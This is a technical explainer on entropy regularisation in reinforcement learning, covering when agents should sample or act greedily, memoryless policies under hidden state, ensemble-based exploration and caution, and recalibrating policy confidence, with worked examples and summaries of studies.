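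With a fixed list of actions, −ln q(a) is never negative, so this adversary can only add to the rewards. When there are two actions, subtracting ln 2 (about 0.69) from both rewards makes the game easier to picture and doesn't change the best policy. The adversary can then either leave the rewards at their original values or lower one and raise the other. To lower one reward by 0.47, it must raise the other by 0.92, and it can never lower either by more than 0.69.

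Suppose the original rewards for two actions are 2 and 1. An agent that always takes the first action is guaranteed only 1.31, while the regularised policy, which takes it 73% of the time, is guaranteed 1.62. Randomising protects against the possibility that the reward favours the wrong action, but not against an error that lowers every reward equally, because no choice of action would help.

The same paper shows that random choice can help when the goal is hidden and the agent can keep trying. For example, suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 80% and otherwise in the right jar. An agent with no memory of its earlier attempts needs the fewest tries on average if it chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of the chance that it holds the cookie. It then chooses left two-thirds of the time and needs 1.8 tries on average, whereas an agent that always looks left never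 finds a cookie in the right jar. Maximum-entropy training can produce this random policy, given a suitable reward. But an agent that remembers where it has looked needs only 1.2 tries on average, without any randomness.

### Robustness to a changed environment

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) extends the result to an adversary that changes how the environment responds to actions. The adversary has a budget, and uses up a lot of it if it makes a transition rare that was common in training. The budget applies on average over the agent's episodes, so the adversary can make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. It can also see which states the policy visits and concentrate its changes there.

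The theorem gives a lower bound on how well the agent does under the worst change within this budget. When the actions are discrete, the budget is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode. A larger coefficient therefore protects the agent against a wider range of changes.

In one of the paper's examples, a system moves along a line from −10 to 10 with random noise. The adversary doubles the variance of the noise and pushes the system by a constant amount at each step. A budget of 10 covers a push of almost 3 units, but a budget below about 5.6 doesn't cover this kind of change at all. A slightly random policy may therefore provide no guarantee against a given disturbance.

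The guarantee also requires training on a pessimistic version of the reward the developer wants the agent to earn. This version combines the logarithm of the original reward with a term for the randomness of the next state. The original reward must be positive, and the second term usually requires a model of the environment. When developers train on the original reward, as they normally do, the theorem guarantees robustness only for some other reward. The result is a lower bound, so the actual worst case may be much better.

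The experiments test whether the benefit appears in practice. In one, a simulated robot pushed a puck to a goal, and the researchers moved the puck after 20 steps. Without the disturbance, policies did well whichever entropy coefficient they were trained with, but only those trained with the largest coefficient coped with larger disturbances. In another, a robot inserted a peg into a hole, and an algorithm searched for the most damaging way to move the hole. Ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both succeeded nearly every time when the hole moved slightly. When it moved 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the maximum-entropy policy worked, and neither worked beyond that.

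The first experiment is stronger evidence for the role of entropy because it varied the coefficient within one algorithm, whereas the comparisons with ordinary training generally changed the algorithm as well. Maximum-entropy policies had usually learned several routes to the goal, so some still worked when an obstacle blocked others. In a navigation task, the maximum-entropy policy was nearly deterministic beside a penalised region and more random after passing it. Adding the same amount of noise everywhere to an ordinary policy got it around a new obstacle but also sent it into the penalised region.

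These results cover limited changes to a known task. Ghosh and colleagues prove that generic randomness can fail on unseen tasks.

### Tasks that need precise actions

Counting future entropy as value can also lead an agent away from its goal. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows this with an agent that first chooses between two states. In the good state, actions range from −1 to 1, and any action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, while all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The good state is better for an agent that can learn the narrow range.

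With an entropy coefficient of 1, SAC's objective reverses the ranking. In the good state, the agent must keep its actions within a range of width 0.2, which has an entropy of ln 0.2, or −1.61, so the state is worth 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. In the bad state, the agent can use the full width of 2, which has an entropy of 0.69, so the state is worth −1 + 0.69 = −0.31. When Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this task, its policy converged on the bad state. PPO, which they ran without an entropy bonus, converged on the good one.

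More training would not fix this, because the bad state has the higher value under the regularised objective. Lowering the entropy coefficient below about 0.87 would fix it, because the good state then has the higher value. An entropy bonus that leaves later entropy out of the action values, as PPO's does, would also avoid this problem.

The paper proves that similar traps can exist in any decision process. Adding certain new states after any chosen state can make the regularised solution there arbitrarily bad, while the policy with the highest ordinary return stays the same. The proof shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does in real tasks.

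In the quadrotor experiments, which are closer to practice, a simulated four-rotor drone had to follow a path. In a simplified version, the agent controlled only the overall thrust and the forward tilt, and SAC learned quickly. In a realistic version, the agent set the speed of each rotor separately. SAC failed every time, while PPO learned to follow the path. In one critical state, SAC applied too little thrust to overcome gravity, because the entropy of later states had raised the value of actions that led to failure.

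PPO also did better at steering a fast vehicle and controlling a four-legged robot. Learning the coefficient improved SAC's results on some of these tasks, but SAC still did not beat PPO. SAC did much better on three other tasks. In one of them, the agent had to get around a wall, and PPO's standard deviation shrank before the agent found the way around.

SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides entropy, so these comparisons alone don't establish the cause. Zhang and colleagues therefore changed SAC itself. They trained one network to predict action values with future entropy and another to predict them without it. When the two predictions differed greatly in a state, the policy learned from the values without entropy. This mostly corrected SAC's behaviour on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks, which is much better evidence that entropy caused the failures. The method has to compare values across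 the whole range of actions, so it would be hard to use with many action dimensions.

### Whether entropy produces simpler policies

Entropy bonuses might also help by leading training to a smoother policy. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with PPO on two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. For each system, they trained ten policies at each of five initial entropy coefficients, including zero. They reduced the coefficient to zero within the first quarter of training, so all the policies finished with the same objective. They then added noise to the observations.

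On the Lorenz system, policies trained with larger initial entropy coefficients generally lost less performance under noise. On the other system, robustness improved up to an intermediate coefficient and got worse at the largest. The product of the norms of the network's weight matrices followed the same pattern, with smaller values where policies were more robust. This product limits how fast the mean action can change with the observation, so smaller values suggest a smoother policy. They are only indirect evidence, because the limit can be far above the actual rate of change.

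The researchers also used Fisher information, which measures how much a small change in the network's weights affects the action probabilities. Less robust policies tended to have more extreme values. This result is weaker evidence that entropy leads to a flatter solution, because Fisher information also depends on the policy's standard deviation. Doubling the standard deviation of a Gaussian policy divides this measure by four, even if its mean actions stay the same.

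The study supports using a moderate entropy bonus early in training, at least for these two systems. Because the effect reversed at the largest coefficient, developers can't assume that more entropy will make a policy smoother.

### Signs that the coefficient is wrong

Developers should track the ordinary return separately from the entropy bonus, since the regularised objective can rise while the agent gets worse at its task. Several signs can then indicate whether to raise or lower the entropy coefficient.

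| Sign | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Entropy falls close to zero while the return is still poor | Too low |
| Training runs settle on different strategies, some much worse than others | Too low |
| A language model solves more problems on one attempt but fewer in 64 attempts | Too low |
| The greedy action earns much more than sampled actions | Too high |
| The return rises quickly when the developer lowers the coefficient late in training | Too high |
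| The agent drifts into states where every action is about equally bad | Too high |

Each sign can have other causes. For example, low entropy is correct if one action is clearly best, and a high learning rate can also make runs differ. The most direct test is to train several policies at each of a few entropy coefficients, such as 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, and compare their ordinary returns with and without realistic disturbances.

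The entropy coefficient can be too high even when greedy and sampled returns differ little. In the example with the good and bad states, SAC's greedy action also led to the bad state. A developer can detect this by training a second network to predict action values without entropy and checking whether it ranks the actions differently in states where a mistake has serious consequences.

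## Whether to sample or take the most probable action

The trained policy outputs action probabilities whatever entropy coefficient the developer chose. Someone then has to decide whether the agent samples from them or takes the most probable (greedy) action. This choice often gets little attention. Eysenbach and Levine point out that many papers train a maximum-entropy policy, which is random by design, and then evaluate its greedy version.

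### What a random slip costs

An agent that observes the full state and knows the value of every action gains nothing from randomness, because some deterministic policy is already optimal. Sampling can also do harm. Suppose a robot's policy gives a damaging action a probability of 0.1% at every step. A robot that always takes the most probable action never takes the damaging one, but a robot that samples has a 63% chance of taking it at least once in a 1,000-step episode. If the robot loses 100 points each time, sampling loses it an average of 100 points per episode.

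Sampling at a lower temperature is a compromise. If the robot has only two actions, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the probability of the damaging one to about one in a million, and the chance of taking it during the episode to 0.1%.

Greedy policies are also easier to test, because they always respond to the same observation in the same way. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) argue in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* that deterministic policies are particularly appealing where predictability and safety are essential.

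An agent that can't observe everything still loses nothing by being deterministic if it remembers all it has seen and done, as *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) notes. Randomness can help when the agent can't remember enough or has to protect itself against an opponent.

### Hidden state without memory

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the agent's observation may not identify the state. A memoryless policy chooses each action based only on the current observation.

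Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, used a small POMDP to show that a policy based only on the current observation may need to be random. The POMDP has two states, which look identical to the agent, and two actions, A and B. A is the right action in one state and B in the other. The right action earns a reward and moves the agent to the other state, while the wrong action earns an equal penalty and leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always takes the same action therefore earns at most one reward before it gets stuck and receives the penalty at every later step.

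With a reward of 1, a penalty of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the returns are as follows.

| How the agent acts | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always takes the same action | −8 at best |
| Takes each action with probability 50% | 0 |
| Alternates between A and B | 8 at worst |
| Sees the state and takes the right action | 10 |

In this task, the random policy beats the best constant choice by 8 points, and larger rewards would widen the gap without limit. Alternating between actions does better still, and it requires the agent only to remember its last action, with no randomness.

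The best mixture can be uneven. In an example from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), three hidden states look the same, and the best memoryless policy takes one of two actions with probability of about 0.39.

A memoryless policy doesn't need to randomise at every observation. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that it can be deterministic, without performing worse, at every observation that only one state can produce. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) had already shown that every POMDP has an optimal memoryless policy with limited randomness. For example, a robot that can't tell two corridors apart may need to randomise in those corridors, but not in a room that looks different from everywhere else.

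It is less clear how often random memoryless policies perform better in practice. Van Zuijlen and Antunes list several studies in which they did, but also cite 2023 experiments that cast doubt on how general the advantage is. They add that a deterministic policy with a long enough record of recent events can come arbitrarily close to the best deterministic policy with full memory.

### Opponents who adapt

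A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors will lose every round to an opponent who notices. A player who chooses each option a third of the time breaks even on average, whatever the opponent does. An opponent can exploit small departures from this mixture. If the player chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two options 30% each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 40% of rounds and loses 30%.

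Eysenbach and Levine use this game to show why random policies are harder to exploit. They also mention John Nash's theorem on the existence of equilibria, which relies on players being able to randomise. A policy with memory still needs randomness in such games, because an opponent can also learn a deterministic rule that depends on the history.

The same reasoning explains why randomness helped against adversaries that changed the agent's rewards or observations. In all these cases, randomness protects the agent only if the adversary must choose its move before it knows which action the agent will draw. An opponent who could see the player's hand before choosing would win every round of rock-paper-scissors against any policy. Randomness also protects only the average result, so a single round can still go badly.

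### How limited training data hide part of a task

Ghosh and colleagues argue that hidden state is a problem even in tasks where the agent seems to see everything. Their argument has four steps:

1. The agent trains on a limited set of situations, such as 200 levels of a game. Many possible environments fit everything that happened on those levels but differ on new ones.
2. Given a prior and the training data, Bayes' rule assigns a probability to each of these environments.
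3. At test time, the agent acts in one of them. It observes the current state, but not which environment it is in.
4. The identity of the environment is therefore a hidden part of the state, which stays fixed throughout the episode. The agent faces a POMDP even if each possible environment is fully observed.

Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part reflects the agent's lack of data. If the prior is correct, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in the epistemic POMDP, so the policy that solves this POMDP does best in new situations. That policy generally uses memory, because what happens early in an episode is evidence about which environment the agent is in. If the agent has no memory, the best policy is generally stochastic.

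Ordinary training looks for a policy that is optimal in a single environment, which can lead to large losses. Suppose an action earns 1 point per step in 99% of the plausible environments and loses 200 in the other 1%, while doing nothing earns 0. Always taking the action is optimal in 99% of the environments, but it loses an average of 1.01 points per step across all of them. Choosing between the action and doing nothing by a coin flip halves that loss, and always doing nothing avoids it.

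The best policy may even use an action that isn't optimal in any plausible environment. Suppose an agent has two switches and is in one of two equally likely environments. The first switch earns 1 in one environment and −2 in the other, and the second switch does the reverse. Leaving both alone earns 0. Each switch loses 0.5 on average, so the best memoryless policy leaves both alone, even though each environment has a switch that earns more. An agent that remembers its rewards can do better over a long episode by trying one switch to learn which environment it is in, then using the right switch from then on.

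### Guessing until the answer is right

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea with FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing in ten categories. The agent sees a picture and guesses its label. If the guess is wrong, the agent loses 1 point and guesses again for the same picture. The episode ends when the agent guesses correctly or has made 20 guesses.

An agent was trained with deep Q-learning on 10,000 pictures. An agent can learn the labels of all the training pictures, so the best policy in training is to give the correct label immediately. On a new picture, the agent gave the same label at every step, so if its first guess was wrong, it repeated the mistake until it ran out of guesses.

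Two simple variants matched the original agent in training and did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a wrong first guess. The other used a classifier to try labels in order of probability, without repeating a failed guess. Poor exploration probably doesn't explain the original agent's failure, because the researchers had put every possible guess for every training picture in its training data.

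An agent can lose many points by repeating a mistake. Suppose its first guess is wrong on 10% of new pictures. If it repeats wrong guesses, it loses an average of 2 points per picture. If it switches to random guesses after a mistake, it loses about 0.9. If it eliminates failed labels and its second guess is always right, it loses 0.1.

An agent that can't remember its failed guesses should use the square-root rule from the cookie-jar example. A short calculation shows why. Let p(y) be the agent's belief that label y is correct, and let π(y) be the probability that it guesses y each time. If y is correct, the agent needs an average of 1/π(y) guesses. Averaging over the agent's beliefs gives

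expected guesses = Σ p(y) / π(y)

Moving a little probability from label b to label a changes this number at a rate of p(b)/π(b)² − p(a)/π(a)². At the minimum no such move can help, so p(y)/π(y)² must be the same for every label. The probability of each guess must therefore be proportional to the square root of the belief:

π(y) = √p(y) / Σ_b √p(b)

The expected number of guesses is then (Σ √p(y))².

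Suppose an agent assigns beliefs of 0.64 and 0.36 to two possible labels. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6, so the agent should guess the more likely label with a probability of 0.8/1.4, or about 57%.

| Policy | Expected guesses | Success if only one guess is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, without memory | Infinite, as it fails forever in 36% of cases | 64% |
| Sampling from the beliefs | 2 | 54% |
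| Square-root rule | 1.96 | 52% |
| Elimination, with memory | 1.36 | 64% |

Sampling from the beliefs takes as many guesses on average here as ignoring them and guessing every label equally often. Each label contributes p(y)/p(y) = 1 to the sum, so the expected number of guesses equals the number of labels. With ten labels, one at 91% and the others at 1% each, sampling from the beliefs takes 10 guesses on average. The square-root rule takes 3.4, although it guesses the 91% label only 51% of the time, and elimination takes 1.45.

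If the agent has only one guess, the greedy policy is best. Eysenbach and Levine mention an experiment that compared Yale students with rats. The students nearly always chose options in proportion to their probabilities, while the rats almost always chose the more likely option, which is the better strategy when each choice stands alone.

Between these extremes, the answer depends on how much later guesses matter. Ghosh and colleagues give a formula for the return at any discount factor γ. With beliefs of 0.64 and 0.36, the formula implies that the best memoryless policy names the more likely label 59% of the time at γ = 0.9 and 71% of the time at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.25 or below, the best memoryless policy always names that label.

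With the same calibrated belief of 64%, the best action probability can therefore be 57%, 71% or 100%. The agent needs good beliefs to find the right policy, but that policy's action probabilities will match those beliefs only by coincidence.

Eysenbach and Levine show that maximum-entropy training with a coefficient of 1 produces the square-root rule only if the reward for each choice is half the logarithm of the belief that it is right. A developer therefore needs to know these beliefs before setting the rewards.

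### Randomness in the wrong places

Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere doesn't solve the epistemic POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy whose randomness ignores the agent's uncertainty can do arbitrarily worse than the best memoryless policy.

Their proof uses a maze that forks repeatedly into left and right. The exit is at the far left or the far right, with equal probability, and any other end point sends the agent back to the start. Under the best memoryless policy, the agent chooses at random at the first fork, then keeps going in the same direction, which it can tell from its position. It finds the exit on half its attempts, however many forks there are.

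A policy that is random at every fork does much worse. If it has at least a 10% chance of a wrong turn at each fork after the first, it finds the exit on at most 6.8% of attempts in a maze with 20 forks, and on at most 0.3% in a maze with 50. A deterministic memoryless policy takes the same route every time, so in at least half of cases it never finds the exit.

Ghosh and colleagues built this maze for the proof, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary entropy bonuses fail this badly. But it shows that a good method would have to randomise only where the agent lacks information. For example, an agent could follow a direct route through a maze like those it trained on, and explore at random in a maze that looks unfamiliar.

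### Two ways to use disagreement

Disagreement among separately trained networks (an ensemble) can help show where the agent lacks information. In 2021, two research groups used this signal in nearly opposite ways.

Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), randomizes actions where the policies in an ensemble disagree. It draws several overlapping samples of the training levels and trains one policy on each. For each action, the combined policy takes the highest probability that any member gives it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. Training also penalizes each member for differing from the combined policy.

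Suppose an ensemble has four members and the agent can go left or right. If all four give left a probability of 97%, the combined policy does too. If three give left 97% and the fourth gives right 97%, the highest probability from any member is the same for both directions, so the combined policy chooses each half the time. A plain average would choose left 74% of the time. LEEP therefore makes the agent more likely than averaging would to try an action that only one member favors.

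Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four ProcGen games in which earlier studies had found large gaps between training and test performance. They used four policies, 200 training levels and five random seeds. The baseline was PPO with an entropy bonus. On new levels, LEEP did better than PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish, it matched PPO's return and varied less between seeds. When they trained on only 50 Maze levels, PPO's return on new levels fell during training to below that of the random policy it started from. LEEP avoided this decline.

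In further tests on Maze and Heist, an ensemble without the penalty improved on PPO, but not as much as LEEP did. Averaging the members' probabilities also worked less well than taking the highest. LEEP's gain therefore came from more than training several networks. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies give only a crude picture of what the agent doesn't know.

Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Cautious*, instead used disagreement to avoid risky actions. In their first task, an agent sees a handwritten digit and earns 1 for naming it correctly and 0 for a mistake. It can also ask for help, which always earns 0.25. After training, the researchers showed the agent pictures of clothing, for which no digit is correct.

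They trained 2,000 networks to predict the rewards. Their algorithm repeatedly draws N of these networks and improves the policy on the k networks that predict the lowest return for it. With k = 1 and N = 20, each update uses only the network with the lowest prediction out of 20. If the predicted rewards for naming a certain digit average 0.6 but the lowest is 0, naming that digit looks better than asking for help on average, but worse in the worst case.

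When the algorithm computed a separate policy for each picture of clothing, the most cautious version asked for help 89% of the time, while a policy that relied on a single network asked less than 2% of the time. On new pictures of digits, all versions were between 96% and 99% accurate, so there was little need for help, and the most cautious version asked for it only 2% of the time.

How cautious the policy was depended on how the researchers defined the worst case. When the algorithm found one policy for all the clothing pictures together, the most cautious version asked for help only 29% of the time. The networks that are most pessimistic on average aren't necessarily the most pessimistic about a given picture.

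A driving task tested caution over many steps. Obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road during training, but also on the road during the test. Cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while policies trained on the average prediction almost always drove at full speed.

Caution also has to be learned from data. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained on only 1% of the digits, the cautious algorithm no longer asked for help more often. The networks had not seen enough examples for their estimates to agree that asking for help was reliably worth 0.25. The method also assumes that the effects of the agent's actions on the state are known, and it stores a separate entry for every state, so it would need major changes to work on large tasks.

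LEEP tends to try an action that only one network rates highly, whereas the cautious method tends to avoid an action if one network predicts a bad outcome. Neither approach is right in general. Trying a disputed action makes sense in a maze, where a wrong turn wastes a little time, but much less sense for a car approaching an obstacle.

### Sampled and greedy play on new levels

The most direct way to choose between sampling and taking the most probable action is to test both on the same policy. Keshari did this in September 2026 with 48 policies, six for each of eight ProcGen games. The policies were trained with PPO on 200 levels for 8 million steps. Each policy then played 384 episodes on new levels with each method. Keshari also measured the return from choosing every action at random on the same levels.

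| Game | Random play | Sampled | Greedy | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | No clear difference |
| fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | Greedy |
| bigfish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | No clear difference |
| coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | Sampled |
| miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | Sampled |
| dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | No clear difference |
| bossfight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | Greedy |
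| heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | Sampled |

In miner, the sampled policies scored about five times as much as random play, but the greedy versions of the same networks scored below random play in all six runs. Someone who tested only the greedy versions would conclude that the agents had learned nothing useful. But in fruitbot, the greedy version scored higher than the sampled one in all six runs.

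Heist shows why the comparison with random play matters. The agent earns 10 for completing a level and 0 otherwise, so the returns imply that it completed 29% of new levels with sampling and 5% with greedy action. Random play completed 32%. The greedy agents were worse than random on both training and new levels, so their smaller gap between the two sets, 0.71 against 1.54 with sampling, is not evidence of better generalisation.

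A greedy agent may do worse than random play because it gets stuck. Even when a policy gives one action only a slightly higher probability than the others, the greedy rule takes that action every time. If the action makes no progress, the agent can repeat it until the episode ends, much like the agent that kept guessing the same label. A random agent will eventually try something else. Keshari considers this explanation plausible but did not test it separately from other possible causes.

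Duplicate actions are another possible explanation. Suppose three buttons that move left have probabilities of 20% each, and a button that moves right has 40%. Moving left has a total probability of 60%, but the greedy rule picks the button that moves right. To test this explanation, Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions, chose the group with the largest total, and took the most probable action in it.

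This changed the agent's choice on 38% of steps in miner, 61% in coinrun and 73% in heist, but returns were lower than under the ordinary greedy rule, at 0.47 in miner, 2.71 in coinrun and 0.08 in heist. Duplicate actions are therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The test doesn't rule them out, because it used one list of equivalent actions per game, and some actions may be equivalent only in certain states. The return in starpilot also fell, from 17.89 to 14.70, which suggests that the lists sometimes grouped actions that had different effects.

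Keshari also examined the published code of twelve ProcGen projects from 2019 to 2025. Eleven tested their agents on new levels, and all eleven sampled the actions of their policy-gradient agents. In nine of them, the line of code that ran the test didn't specify how to choose actions, so the surrounding code sampled by default. This doesn't make the published results wrong, but a developer who switches one of these agents to greedy action can't assume that it will perform as reported.

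One independent researcher ran the study on a small compute budget, and it covers only one training algorithm and half of ProcGen's 16 games. The agents were also fairly weak. They averaged 0.19 on new levels, on a scale where 0 is roughly the score of an agent that can't see the screen and 1 is the maximum. Better-trained policies tend to be more certain, so the choice of rule would matter less for them.

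Keshari trained agents for 25 million steps on three of the games. Greedy action scored higher on average than sampling in starpilot and fruitbot, but in heist it still scored 0.92, against 3.00 for sampling and 3.15 for random play. More training alone therefore doesn't guarantee that greedy action will do as well as sampling.

### Which rule to use

A developer can work through these steps in order:

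1. If the agent faces an opponent who can adapt, use a random policy designed for that game. Ordinary training doesn't necessarily produce the right mixture.
2. Otherwise, if the agent can remember what it has seen and tried, train it to use that memory and let it act greedily. At a minimum, stop it from repeating an action that has just failed in the same situation.
3. If the agent gets only one attempt, or a wrong action could do lasting damage, take the greedy action. Include a safe option, such as asking for help, and check that the agent chooses it in unfamiliar situations.
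4. If the agent has no useful memory and can retry cheaply, consider sampling. Where possible, limit it to situations that are ambiguous or in which separately trained models disagree, and exclude actions known to be dangerous.
5. Before deployment, test both rules on new tasks and compare them with random play. If the difference between the rules is too small to measure, prefer the greedy one because it is more predictable. If neither rule clearly beats random play, the policy needs more training or more varied data.

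## Recalibrating a policy after training

Once the rule for choosing actions is settled, a developer can correct the confidence the system reports without changing the trained weights. Recalibration fits a simple function, often with one or two parameters, to examples the policy did not train on (a calibration set). Temperature scaling corrects a distribution over actions, while Platt scaling corrects a single score, so the two methods need different data.

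### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling takes the softmax with temperature T and lets data determine T. The calibration set consists of n states, each with a known correct action, usually the one an expert took. The developer chooses the T that minimises the average negative log-probability of the correct actions:

L(T) = −(1/n) Σ ln p_T(a_i | s_i)

Here p_T(a_i | s_i) is the probability of the correct action in state i at temperature T. A developer who has only the probabilities can get the same result by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1.

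The fit can go wrong when the calibration set contains no mistakes. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that the loss then keeps falling as the temperature T approaches zero, so the fit makes the policy completely certain. That is correct for a policy that never errs, but a small calibration set can easily miss a policy's errors. A policy that is right 95% of the time has a 36% chance of making no mistakes in 20 examples. Requiring T to be at least 1 prevents the fit from increasing confidence.

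### Platt scaling

Platt scaling takes one confidence score c and replaces it with

g(c) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · c + b)))

The developer chooses w and b to minimise the negative log-likelihood on a calibration set of scores and outcomes from the policy's own episodes.

The agent reported 0.95 in 60 episodes and succeeded in 70% of them. It reported 0.65 in 40 episodes and succeeded in 60% of those. The best fit, w = 1.47 and b = −0.55, turns the two scores into 0.70 and 0.60. Dividing their log-odds by a fitted temperature of 3.3 gives 0.71 and 0.55. A temperature can't match both success rates here, and it can never move a confidence from above 50% to below it. Neither method changes AUROC, because both keep the scores in the same order.

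### Separating reported confidence from action choice

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number, which keeps their order, so a greedy agent behaves the same at every temperature. Mattei and Loureiro prove that it is the only correction linear in the logits that never changes the top choice.

Changing the temperature does affect the behavior of an agent that samples its actions. If the robot has only two actions and gives the damaging one a probability of 0.1%, a temperature of 2 raises that probability to 3.1%. In a 1,000-step episode, the robot then takes the damaging action about 31 times instead of once.

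The effect can be far larger in a language model. Suppose a model reports 99.99% confidence in its answers but is right 70% of the time. A temperature of 10.9 reduces the reported confidence to 70%. Suppose also that one token in an answer has a probability of 99.99% and 100,000 other tokens share the rest equally. If the developer also used that temperature to sample tokens, the model would choose that token about once in 15,000 attempts.

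The system should therefore report the recalibrated confidence but act on the original distribution. A developer who wants to sample at a new temperature has to measure success again.

Raising the temperature of each token doesn't always make a language model's full output more varied, either. In Mattei and Loureiro's example, a model writes two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 51%. After a 1, the second token is also 1 with probability 51%, but after a 0 it is almost always 0. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.33 reduces the entropy of the pair from 1.077 to 1.058 nats, because the first token is more often 0, which makes the second predictable.

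### Confidence from a robot's action tokens

Zollo and Zemel studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. OpenVLA, one of their four models, divides each command into seven dimensions, one of which controls the gripper. For each dimension, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and the robot uses the most probable one. The model's confidence in the command is the average probability of the seven chosen tokens.

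They measured this confidence before the robot's first movement, in 500 simulated trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task suite. The table shows six of these combinations. Its last column gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the success rate.

| Model and task suite | Success rate | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Object | 88.0% | 0.060 | 0.108 | 0.106 |
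| OpenVLA, Goal | 75.8% | 0.151 | 0.207 | 0.183 |
| OpenVLA, 10 | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |
| NORA, Goal | 88.0% | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
| NORA, Object | 96.0% | 0.210 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |

Of the four models, OpenVLA and MolmoAct tended to be better calibrated on tasks where they succeeded more often. NORA and UniVLA showed no clear trend. Zollo and Zemel suggest the difference arises because OpenVLA and MolmoAct learn probabilities for the movements themselves, while the other two use compressed codes for actions.

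The constant forecast has a lower Brier score than the raw confidence in all 22 combinations. It has a small advantage because it uses the success rate from the same trials, but raw confidence was still a poor forecast of success at this stage, even where ECE was low.

The best way to combine the token probabilities also varied between models. The mean had the lowest ECE on average, but the minimum was better for MolmoAct (0.083 against 0.116) and the maximum was better for UniVLA (0.049 against 0.123).

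Calibration improved sharply until about halfway through an episode, then levelled off or got worse. Confidence also separated successful from failed trials best around the same point. Later in an episode, a policy may still assign high confidence to the robot's next movement even though the robot has knocked over a bottle and can no longer complete the task. Averaging the confidence over all steps so far improved the Brier score but generally increased ECE, because failed trials still had high average confidence.

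A monitor could use this pattern by letting the robot start, then checking its confidence just before it touches a fragile object. In one trial, confidence fell sharply before the robot reached a wine bottle that it later knocked down. In another, confidence fell below the proposed threshold during a grasp that succeeded, so this rule would have stopped that attempt too.

### Prompt ensembles and action-wise Platt scaling

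A robot's confidence can depend on the wording of its instruction. Zollo and Zemel had a language model rewrite each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the robot's confidence over the rewrites, while the robot still followed the original. For OpenVLA, this prompt ensemble reduced ECE from 0.088 to 0.053 on the Spatial tasks, from 0.060 to 0.036 on Object and from 0.151 to 0.116 on Goal. It made little difference for the other models, and ECE for MolmoAct rose from 0.113 to 0.114.

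Brier scores improved much less. The ensemble beat the constant forecast in only three of the 12 combinations tested, and by 0.001 or less. The ensemble mostly corrected the average level of confidence, without making it much easier to tell which trials would fail. It also averaged some confidences that belonged to different movements. On the Goal tasks, a rewritten instruction produced exactly the same six-part arm movement only 10% of the time, though most differences were small.

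Calibration also varied between the parts of a command, with ECE up to twice as high for some as for others. Action-wise Platt scaling therefore fits a separate w and b for each part and averages the seven corrected scores. In tests with 100 trials for fitting and 400 for evaluation, it consistently had a lower ECE than ordinary Platt scaling, by almost 20% in some cases.

All of these trials took place in simulation, on tasks similar to the training tasks, so the numbers may not carry over to real robots or unfamiliar tasks.

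### Using the whole episode

The probability a policy gives an action can be unrelated to whether the task succeeds. Suppose human demonstrators open and close an empty gripper at random while moving the arm. A policy that copies them perfectly gives each gripper action a probability of 50%, although the choice doesn't affect the task. Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) use a similar case in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* to show that recalibration needs data on task outcomes, since expert action labels may not be enough.

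One method trains a separate predictor that takes in the sequence of action probabilities so far. The prediction with the lowest expected Brier score at each step is the chance of success given everything observed up to then. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, this chance is the policy's value function, so methods for learning value functions can also learn confidence. Ordinary training compares every prediction with the final outcome, whereas temporal-difference learning moves each prediction towards the next one and uses the outcome only for the last prediction.

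On held-out tasks, temporal-difference training gave consistently lower Brier scores than ordinary training, averaged over 21 ways of splitting the tasks. Using only action probabilities, it matched or beat SAFE, an earlier failure detector that uses the robot model's internal state. This is evidence that the sequence of action probabilities contains useful information even where the raw confidence before the first movement predicts success poorly.

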